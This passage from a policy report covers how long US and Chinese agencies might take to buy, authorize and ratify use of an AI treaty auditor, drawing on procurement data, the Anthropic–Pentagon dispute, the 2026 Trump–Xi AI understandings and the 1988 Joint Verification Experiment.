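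Forethought accepts that speeding up every kind of coordination technology would be risky. It favours versions that are hard to misuse, such as facilitation tools whose workings everyone can see, and argues that people will build the others anyway, perhaps with less care. It also hopes that better coordination will help the rest of society resist conspiracies, but admits that nobody has yet shown convincingly which versions are safe to promote.

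Treaty tools are easier to protect than general-purpose ones because they have few legitimate users. An AI auditor's operator could accept only governments as clients, publish the questions the auditor answers, and require several parties to approve before anyone acts on a finding, all without exposing the underlying records. These rules would do little to stop a group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, although the group's members would have to agree on whose computers to trust.

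## Procurement, accreditation and authorization in national security agencies

Even if engineers built an AI auditor that worked well and that both Washington and Beijing could check, an American agency would still have to buy it and get permission to run it. Agencies go through these steps for every AI tool, including those that don't involve a rival country, so their ordinary purchases give a baseline for how long adoption takes. Far more is public about the American process than about the Chinese one.

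### From a requirement to a contract

An office first writes a requirement stating what the tool has to do, then looks for money. The Pentagon starts planning each year's budget about two years ahead, so an office with a new idea has to wait, use flexible research funds or take money from something else.

Buying AI before defining what it must do saves time but can cause trouble later. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). One was Maven, which searches images for possible military targets. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements in order to get it quickly, and officials then found that they couldn't hold suppliers to weekly deliveries. An agency that bought an AI treaty auditor this way might have no contractual limit on how often the auditor could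 make false accusations.

Estimates of how long it takes to award a contract differ because they measure from different starting points. Federal News Network reports that the Pentagon's median time from inviting offers to awarding a contract fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 days in 2022 for contracts and orders above $250,000. GAO found that the median for those above $50 million rose by 70 days over the same period. These figures leave out the time an agency spends before it invites offers. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the standard federal rules can take two years to award, partly because internal approval can take up to a year.

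Agencies can speed up a purchase by placing an order under an existing contract or by using an "other transaction agreement", which is generally exempt from the standard purchasing rules. The Pentagon made such agreements with four AI companies in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. But when the federal disaster agency used an existing contract to meet a deadline, it couldn't require the supplier to test the AI planning tool after the award.

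### Authorization to operate

An agency that has bought a tool still can't switch it on. Federal guidance tells agencies to obtain an authorization to operate before they deploy AI, which means that a senior official formally accepts the risk of running the system. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows the process through these steps:

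1. The programme finds an authorizing official who has legal authority over the system and time to consider it. No central directory exists, and at least one programme met a backlog of more than a year.
2. It finds out what that official requires. The forms may be on a portal that it needs separate permission to use.
3. It rates the sensitivity of the data and selects security controls from a catalogue of more than 1,000. Most military and intelligence systems need several hundred.
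4. The contractor puts the controls in place and uploads evidence.
5. An assessor checks the evidence and the system.
6. The official decides whether to accept the risk. One official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff.
7. The programme monitors the system and applies again when the authorization expires, usually after one to three years.

These steps run mostly in sequence. A contractor could start on security before the contract is awarded, but often doesn't know what the official will want. Carroll cites an earlier GAO review in which the contracts for three of five weapons programmes lacked cybersecurity process requirements when they were awarded.

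Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no official benchmark for how long the whole process or any stage takes. FedTech (2025) reports an industry working group's estimate that a first authorization takes six months to three years and sometimes costs more than $1.5 million. A cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months, and more than half the projects had lost time waiting for credentials or access to a portal. Carroll concludes that newcomers spend a disproportionate share of the time on the first few steps, before anyone assesses the system's security. AI can draft the documents faster, but applicants still have to wait for overbooked officials.

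The official also has little reason to hurry, because a breach can damage their career but nobody holds them responsible for the consequences of a delay.

### Classified networks, testing and routine use

A tool that handles secrets must meet stricter standards. The Pentagon sorts computing environments by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, level 6 covers secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. According to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, newer AI suppliers say the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months. The process used to take 18 months or longer.

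It isn't clear what those three months include. Eight companies signed agreements in May 2026 to put their AI on classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) described their systems as approved, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish whether all eight had full authorization or some were still on a fast track to it. A tool that reads raw intelligence also needs a separate authorization from the intelligence agencies, under their own rules.

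Testing should begin before the contract and continue after deployment, but officials at the government's standards institute told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet. Staff training can overlap with the security work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that staff need to learn about automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine. An official would show this bias by treating an automated auditor's warning as proof of cheating.

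| Stage | Reported duration | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and budget | About two years in the normal budget cycle | Before the contract |
| Contract | Median of 32 days from invitation to award, but up to two years with preparation | After funding |
| First authorization to operate | Six months to three years | Can overlap with the contract, but must finish before use |
| Classified networks | Formerly 18 months or more, now under three according to suppliers | Overlaps with authorization |
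| Testing | No standard duration | Before the contract and throughout use |
| Training | No standard duration | Can overlap with authorization |

If an agency finished the contract before starting the authorization, the two together would take between seven months and five years. The timing model's 24-month average falls within that range, though the model also has to cover the earlier and later stages.

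By February 2026, agencies had retired three of the 13 tools that GAO examined. One of the three, meant to detect signs of suicide risk in veterans' survey responses, never entered production. In a separate review of 24 Pentagon business systems, GAO found that seven had fallen behind schedule since January 2023, by a median of 15 months.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Recent reforms mostly help software that has already been authorized. Under continuous authorization, an official approves a team's process for developing and checking its software, so the team can release updates without seeking approval each time. An Air Force unit pioneered this in 2018, and the Pentagon set department-wide criteria in 2024. Carroll points out that continuous authorization speeds up later updates but doesn't make the first authorization easier.

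The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, announced in September 2025, is broader. It is meant to replace checklists with automated monitoring and a smaller set of critical controls, and to encourage officials to accept one another's assessments. It is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. FedRAMP, a programme that assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use it, is automating its reviews under the name FedRAMP 20x, but only for unclassified services.

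Section 1521 of the defence policy law for 2026 targets the incentive to delay authorizations. It requires deadlines, a way to appeal when authorizations stall, written reasons for delays, and reports to Congress twice a year. Carroll considers it the only reform that changes what officials are held accountable for. The section doesn't bind the intelligence agencies, so a treaty auditor that used intelligence data could still face delays there.

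GenAI.mil is the best evidence of how quickly the Pentagon can adopt commercial AI. The Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025 to give more than three million people access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. It had 1.3 million users within five months, and by September more than two million people were using it in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

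Adding a second supplier was slower. Officials said in December that other models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, would soon follow. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported a planned early July launch, which then slipped by almost two months. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT became available on 31 August, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) says that months of security testing came first. ChatGPT therefore took nearly nine months to reach an existing unclassified platform, even though it was famous and had strong political support.

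Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 included a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement", meaning that the military should get new models within 30 days of their public release (Courtney, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). That may be realistic for a new version of a model that officials have already approved, but ChatGPT's delay suggests that it isn't realistic for a new supplier.

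### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had already met the technical requirements. The military began using its model Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) recounts that defence leaders worried about how much they depended on Claude.

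The two sides fell out over the terms of use. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and on 26 February it refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

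The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled the designation unlawful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin also noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon replied on 3 September that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

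In a separate case on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the ruling a victory for the Pentagon. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of those judges had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing.

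The technology's opacity helped the government defend its decision in court, but the Pentagon singled out Anthropic because of their disagreement over terms. It was buying rival models at the same time, and those are just as opaque.

A shared auditor could face the same kind of dispute, since it would need strict limits on its use. Beijing would be unlikely to hand over records if Washington could use the auditor to pick targets. If a binding treaty set the limits, "any lawful use" might already exclude the forbidden uses, but an informal understanding would give less protection. The case also shows that a government can drop a tool much faster than it adopted it. The military had used Claude since 2024, and Hegseth went from an ultimatum to a formal exclusion in a week.

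### China and the International Atomic Energy Agency

China's Cybersecurity Review Measures of 2022 set time limits for one relevant kind of approval. Operators of critical infrastructure must seek a review before they buy network products that could affect national security. The first stage takes up to 45 working days, and other agencies then have 15 working days to respond. If they disagree, a special review normally takes up to 90 more. The whole process can therefore take about seven months, or longer if officials extend the last stage. In 2023 regulators took only seven weeks to find that products from the American chipmaker Micron posed a security risk, and they told operators to stop buying them.

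These rules don't govern the Chinese military, which publishes much less about how it approves software. An authoritarian government does not necessarily move quickly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both Washington and Beijing, the people who know how to evaluate advanced AI are not the people with authority. Several Chinese ministries, the security services and the army all have some claim to authority over AI, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of the most advanced models.

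Before inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency rely on a new camera, seal or detector, the agency tests it in the laboratory and in the field, has specialists look for ways to tamper with it, and then authorizes it for inspections. This can take years, but the agency can then use the same equipment in many countries. It still has to arrange each installation with the host country. Similarly, an international body that owned an AI auditor could spare governments from each having to buy and authorize their own. Each government would still have to decide whether to let the auditor read its records.

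### Why a tool shared with a rival is harder to approve

An American authorization covers a particular combination of people, procedures and technology doing a particular job. If an agency approves an auditor for fishing records and later wants to use it on missile records, it needs a new authorization. The agency can reuse some of the work, since software designed for a platform the government has already secured can inherit more than 80% of the required controls. But a platform American officials control would not reassure the Chinese government.

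American officials are supposed to accept one another's assessments where possible, but often they don't. In Carroll's hypothetical example, an Army official rejects an Air Force assessment of the same drone software because the two services use different formats and methods and prefer different controls. American officials would trust a Chinese ministry's assessment far less, so each government would probably repeat the whole process.

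Updates would be a continuing problem. Continuous authorization works because officials trust one team to keep changing its software, but two rivals that have checked a specific version of a model will want it to stay unchanged, and both governments would have to approve every change. If each approval took six months and the model needed a security fix every three, the approved version would always be out of date. Monitoring would also be difficult, because American security teams often ask for administrator access to the systems they watch, and neither rival could give the other's team that much control over a shared auditor.

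Counterintelligence officers would also ask what the other side could learn from the tool, including from its queries. If an American delegation had the auditor look for a particular shipment, Chinese officials might work out which source had told Washington about it. Governments also ban some foreign code outright. The US defence policy law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems, with limited exceptions, and the Micron decision suggests how Beijing might treat an American model.

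The US Energy Department has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society. A newer voluntary scheme gives officials up to 30 days to review advanced models before release. However, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government won't publish its rules and may classify its benchmarks. Secret tests can satisfy American officials without giving Chinese officials any reason to accept the results.

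Governments could avoid some of these obstacles by running the auditor in the kind of jointly overseen building that Harack and RAND describe, with no connection to either side's networks. Officials would then have to accept risk only to the records they brought in.

### Whether priority matters more than procedure

Agencies can move fast when leaders see urgent military value. The Pentagon funded Maven before it had written proper requirements, and according to its suppliers, it cut the wait for classified networks from 18 months to three. The formal rules changed much less than the speed did. Urgency isn't always enough, since major weapons still take more than 12 years on average, according to a GAO report described in Breaking Defense (2026). But for commercial software, much of the usual delay seems to come from low priority.

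The risks of fielding AI quickly are greater for an auditor than for a chatbot, because a false accusation against a nuclear power could start a crisis, while a clerk can correct a chatbot's bad draft. GAO warned in June 2026 that the push to field weapons faster could outpace the Pentagon's independent testing office, as Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports.

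The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows that procedure needn't take years, even between rivals, when a crisis has just frightened both governments. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct teleprinter link, and had it working by 30 August. To protect their own codes, they used encryption machines that anyone could buy from a Norwegian company. However, a teleprinter is much easier to trust than an AI model, because it only carries messages and makes no judgments about them.

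Both governments have to move quickly, because the Pentagon can't make up for delays in Beijing. If urgency cut both governments' average times from 24 months to three, the chance that coordination comes before the first of the 20 attacks in the timing model would rise from 0.4% to about 13%.

A treaty auditor has few supporters who could create that kind of urgency. GenAI.mil helped millions of people with their own work, and Maven gave commanders targets. An auditor would mostly help diplomats and arms control officials, who have less money and influence, and its benefits would depend on a rival's cooperation. Its first strong supporter in either capital may be a leader who has just come through a crisis, when the harm the auditor was meant to prevent may already have happened.

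## Domestic ratification and the agreements that avoid it

An agency can decide whether its officials may run an AI auditor, but its approval doesn't oblige the country to open its records to that auditor. A binding promise to open them may need the legislature's approval.

### From signature to force

When governments sign a treaty, they settle its text and signal that they intend to join. By custom, a country that has signed shouldn't undermine the treaty's purpose, but the detailed terms don't bind it yet. Ratification is the state's formal consent to those terms. The treaty enters into force, and starts to bind its members, once enough of the right countries have ratified.

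In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have voted for it. If all 100 are present, 34 can block it. In China, the foreign ministry and any other ministry involved send the text to the State Council (the cabinet), which passes it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The committee, a smaller body within the legislature, usually meets every two months and decides by majority. The president then ratifies the treaty. A 1990 law requires this route for political treaties and for those that conflict with existing Chinese law, while the State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself.

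Communist Party leaders in effect settle the Standing Committee's decision in advance, so a treaty can pass at a single session if they want it and wait indefinitely if they don't. China, for example, signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and still hasn't ratified it.

### What a negotiator can bring home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a negotiator as playing two games at once, one against the other country and one against the people at home who must approve the result. A country's "win-set" is the set of deals those people would approve, so two countries can ratify a deal only if it lies in both win-sets. Putnam counts informal approval as ratification, so an authoritarian state has a win-set too. In China it might depend on the army and the security services.

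Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many inspections a year each will allow. In the Senate, 55 members would vote for any deal, 25 would vote against any deal, and 20 would vote for one only if it had at least a 90% chance of catching a violation within a year. The president needs 67 votes and so has to satisfy those 20. Chinese leaders will accept at most six inspections a year, because each one exposes secrets.

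If one inspection has a 20% chance of finding a violation, n inspections have a 1 − 0.8ⁿ chance. Reaching 90% takes 11 inspections, so no deal can pass in both countries. Suppose an AI auditor flags suspicious records beforehand, raising each inspection's chance of finding a violation to 40%. Five inspections then have a 92% chance of finding one, so a deal with five or six inspections would pass in both countries without either becoming friendlier.

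The auditor could also shrink China's win-set. If Chinese leaders consider letting it read their records an intrusion in itself and lower their limit to four inspections, there is again no deal. Better verification also wins over only the senators who worry about cheating. If ten of the 55 supporters turned against any agreement with China, a perfect auditor would bring the total to 65 votes, two short of the 67 needed.

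A negotiator can also gain from a small win-set, because "my Senate would never accept that" gives the other side a good reason to concede. Each side therefore has an incentive to exaggerate the opposition it faces at home, and the other may not know when to believe it.

Negotiators faced almost exactly this problem in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number. Instead they left out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect, and banned tests in the air, in space and under water. Each side could check compliance with its own national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other remote methods a state uses to monitor another. The treaty took effect 66 days after it was signed.

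Leaders can also enlarge a win-set by offering something to people who might object. *The ratification premium* argues that even presidents known as doves can overcome domestic constraints, for example by making deals with other elites. To win senators' approval of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, President Obama promised to spend more than $80 billion over ten years on the US nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26.

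### Five treaties

The time from signature to force has ranged from months to decades.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Time taken | Whose ratification it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | About 6 months | United States and Soviet Union |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | About 10 months | United States and Russia |
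| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months | Any 65 states |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 3 July 1974 | 11 December 1990 | 16 years 5 months | United States and Soviet Union |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Not yet | Over 30 years so far | 44 named states |

A treaty can face a long delay even when it has few parties. The Threshold Test Ban had only two, yet it took sixteen years to enter into force. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials doubted that they could accurately measure Soviet explosions from a distance. After a joint experiment in 1988, the two governments signed a new protocol in June 1990 that improved verification. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 98 votes to none, and it took effect in December.

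Of the five cases, this one best supports the idea that verification makes more deals acceptable. But the Cold War was ending in 1990, and senators who had come to fear Moscow less might have accepted weaker checks. The INF Treaty also supports the idea, since it let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

Which countries must ratify a treaty can matter more than how many do. The Chemical Weapons Convention could enter into force 180 days after any 65 countries ratified it. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list that includes India, Pakistan and North Korea, which haven't signed, so it isn't in force even though more than 170 countries have ratified it. Under the chemical convention's rule, it would have taken effect in the early 2000s, though without the United States and China. President Clinton signed the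 test ban, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, meaning that a leader makes a promise in good faith and then can't get it approved.

Deadlines also seem to help. The Senate approved the INF Treaty two days before President Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow, where they exchanged the ratification documents. It approved New START two weeks before newly elected senators took their seats, and the Chemical Weapons Convention five days before the convention was due to take effect, whether or not the United States had joined.

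A different choice of treaties would have suggested different lessons. START I, signed in 1991, had detailed inspections and two willing presidents, but took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union broke up, leaving its nuclear weapons in four countries. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification measures of its own and took a year to enter into force, slightly longer than New START, which had regular inspections. Five cases, or seven with these two, are too few to separate the effect of verification from those of membership, leadership and luck. They include no two-party arms control treaty between the United States and China, because the two countries have never ratified one.

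Counting from signature also leaves out the negotiations, which are most of the work. The INF talks began in 1981, so the quick ratification followed six years of negotiation. Such a table omits deals that negotiators abandoned.

For the timing model, the successful cases suggest that ratification might add little delay. A ten-month ratification would usually finish before the two governments' other work, which averages 36 months, if both ran at the same time. Starting ratification only after that work would extend the total to 46 months. The larger danger is that a legislature never approves the treaty.

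### When coordinating AI needs ratification

Giving a rival's inspectors, human or automated, a binding right to see military records would probably require a treaty or new legislation. Since 1961 American law has barred the president from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or weapons except through a treaty or an act of Congress. An act of Congress needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. Congress used this route in 1972 to approve the first agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic missiles, which took effect about four months after it was signed.

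Even a ratified treaty may need a further domestic law before it can be fully carried out. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in effect for about 18 months when Congress passed the law that let inspectors into private American plants. An AI auditor that read the records of private arms manufacturers might need a similar law.

Most early uses of coordinating AI would not need ratification. Two ministries can run a low-stakes pilot or exchange data under a memorandum, and a government can run a model on evidence it already collects under a treaty. In the United States the executive branch can usually authorise such steps itself, and in China a ministry or the State Council often can. These steps still need procurement and security approval, and the experience of American agencies suggests that this can take longer than a successful ratification.

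An agreement can produce results before it is ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect the 150-kiloton limit from 1976, 14 years before it bound them. Neither the United States nor China announced a nuclear explosion in the quarter-century after they signed the comprehensive ban. If two governments began using an AI auditor after signature and changed their behaviour because of its findings, the adoption lag would end then, whatever their legislatures did later.

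### Agreements a successor can drop

An executive agreement is an international agreement that a US president makes without the Senate's two-thirds vote, either on the president's own authority or with permission from Congress. It binds the country under international law. A political commitment is a promise with no legal force.

Agreements that avoid ratification can take effect immediately. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on avoiding dangerous encounters between their navies at sea, and it took effect the same day. It has lasted for decades, through presidents with very different views of Moscow, partly because naval officers on both sides found it useful.

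The nuclear deal with Iran did not last as long. The Obama administration treated it as a political commitment, and it was implemented in January 2016, six months after it was concluded. President Trump abandoned it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Good verification of Iran's compliance could not ensure that a new president would support the deal.

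Treaties are only somewhat harder for a president to abandon. Trump took the United States out of the INF Treaty in 2019 under its withdrawal clause, without asking the Senate. Still, a treaty has usually won votes from both parties, and leaving one tends to do a president more political damage than dropping a predecessor's promise.

The risk that a new president will cancel the agreement is greater for an AI auditor than for a hotline because an auditor takes longer to adopt. If a president agreed to one on the first day of a four-year term and the two governments took 36 months to start using it, they would have a year of use before a successor could cancel it. If the president agreed halfway through the term, the successor would take office before the auditor was in use. Chinese officials can make the same calculation and may decide not to spend money on their half. A quick agreement can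 therefore lengthen the adoption lag if neither side expects it to last.

### Safety in parallel

Governments can also act without exchanging promises. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2026) thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does, and a binding agreement would be a bonus.

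The two governments would still talk, and could share warnings about new threats and ways of testing whether a model can, for example, design a new pathogen or escape its operator's control. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build more capable models, so Sheehan would favour exchanges that do far more for safety than for capability. He would probably want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

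Each side would also learn from the talks how well the other understands the risks. American officials can't simply trust that China tests for a danger, but after a detailed conversation they can often judge whether Chinese officials have thought seriously about the problem, which helps them predict what China will do. Sheehan warns against using the dialogue to trade safety measures for looser chip export limits, because he doubts that a government would do difficult safety work well merely as a concession.

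Both countries already have measures of the kind he means. China requires developers to register and test models, and has rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as speeding up adoption while keeping the systems in use controllable and someone accountable for them.

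In the timing model, parallel measures don't have to wait for the slower government. If Washington improves its safeguards in six months and Beijing takes three years, the world gets part of the benefit after six months. The United States and the Soviet Union moved even faster in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from its ships, and invited Moscow to respond. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. No legislature voted on the exchange, but there were also no inspections, and American officials later questioned whether Russia had kept all its promises.

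Parallel action works best for safeguards that benefit a country even if its rival does nothing, such as testing a model before public release. It is less suited to giving up a useful weapon, because a country that does so may be worse off if its rival keeps it. Each side then needs some assurance about the other, and parallel measures provide little. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

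### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

All the agreements that the US and Chinese governments have made about AI in 2026 were made without ratification. They agreed to hold a dialogue after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. In September, when they announced the dialogue and the incident channel, each government published its own text. The two versions quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese one says "in" November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

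The understanding on military AI that followed in November is even less formal. Most of what is public about it comes from a television interview that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on 20 November, the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". These rules differ, because the first might cover a computer's choice of a single target and the second only the start of a large operation.

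Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) notes that the governments released no joint text and didn't say how they would enforce the commitment. He quotes Trump as promising "joint guardrails" and Xi as calling for AI to remain under human control. But Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The leaders did put other promises in writing, in a joint statement with President Putin of Russia on reducing nuclear risks.

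A written text would make the promise clearer but hardly easier to check. Satellites can photograph missiles, but they can't show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or approved it automatically. The evidence would be in command records and software logs, which each military would be very reluctant to show the other. A trustworthy AI auditor would be valuable for checking these records.

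The promise may still do some good. Each government could write the rule into its own military orders and publish as much of them as it safely can. Officers would have an instruction to follow, and a later violation would at least break a domestic rule. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar statement about keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, also with no way to verify it. The new understanding appears to extend that principle to other military decisions, under a US president who has dropped several of his predecessors' agreements.

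## Joint experiments and trial periods for monitoring technology

Rivals can test a monitoring method before they commit to the agreement it would verify. In a joint trial, they run the monitoring equipment together and compare results, and either side can withdraw afterwards. The best-known example is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped bring the Threshold Test Ban Treaty into force in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

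### Why Soviet tests looked too big

The treaty's limit of 150 kilotons was about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves they sent through the earth. Seismologists used a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

The value of *a* depends on the local rock. American scientists knew it for Nevada, where they could compare the waves with the known yields of their own explosions. But the rock around Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, absorbs less of a wave's energy. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*, report that an explosion there should produce waves more than twice as large as those from an equal explosion in Nevada. Doubling the size of the waves adds 0.3 to the magnitude, so anyone who used Nevada's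 value of *a* would overestimate the yield by a factor of about 2.5 and could mistake a legal 100-kiloton test for an illegal 250-kiloton one.

The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. Several well-known American seismologists replied that it had never done so, once the estimates accounted for the rock at the test site. Because the experts disagreed, officials could choose those who supported their position. Soviet censors cut articles about the alleged violations out of foreign journals, including those that defended the Soviet Union.

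Washington wanted to replace the distant seismic measurements with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers bury a cable close to the nuclear device, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. Electrical pulses measure how fast the cable shortens, which shows how powerful the explosion was. This avoids most of the uncertainty about the rock between the explosion and distant seismometers, but inspectors have to work beside a rival's nuclear test.

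According to Amramina and Pilipenko, CORRTEX worked poorly below about 75 kilotons, and most seismologists preferred seismic methods. Many also suspected that Washington was promoting CORRTEX to delay a ban on all tests. Both writers belong to the Moscow institute that supplied the Soviet seismologists, so their account of American motives may be one-sided.

### The scientists' own stations

Joint monitoring began with scientists outside the American government. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations near Semipalatinsk and three near the Nevada site. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987) record in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that American university researchers set up the first one on 9 July. Private foundations provided most of the American money.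 The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that the July station was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

The researchers first used portable instruments to find quiet sites. They then installed permanent stations with sensors in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep. The Soviet authorities kept them off the test site, so the stations stood 200 to 300 kilometres away.

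The American side of the exchange went more slowly. In November 1986 the State Department refused to let the Soviet scientists into Nevada, so they had to choose their sites from documents. Berger and colleagues expected the American stations to start work in spring 1987, but Amramina and Pilipenko date the start to early 1988.

The two networks then recorded chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes. The scientists found that three stations could reliably detect explosions of about 10 tonnes and locate them to within a few kilometres. In Kazakhstan, a seismograph began to move two minutes before one planned explosion, and many observers thought somebody had fired early. An American seismologist immediately recognised the signal as a distant earthquake, and the explosion followed on schedule.

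The project depended partly on the Soviet government. The Soviet Academy was a state body, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to prove that he was serious about arms control. But he had to overrule or bypass his own defence ministry, which opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests.

### The experiment of 1988

The two governments agreed in December 1987 to design an official experiment, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed terms in Moscow in May 1988. Each country would explode one nuclear device at its own site while scientists from both measured the yield. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the American aim was to give Moscow the information it needed to accept the routine use of CORRTEX.

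This took a lot of preparation. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* has photographs of American airmen loading 130,000 pounds (about 59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk. Specialists who had spent their careers designing weapons against each other had to share control rooms and agree where to put the cables.

The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In another statement in the Reagan Library, the White House said the same day that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive.

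The seismic method also did well. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used curves that seismologists had derived before the experiment to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, close to what the instruments at the site had measured. Soviet and American specialists used the results to reassess earlier Soviet tests and concluded that none at Semipalatinsk had exceeded 150 kilotons.

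Negotiators spent another 21 months turning the experiment into rules. The protocol of June 1990 adopted both methods. It let the monitoring country take measurements and make inspections at the site of large explosions, and use three seismic stations inside the testing country.

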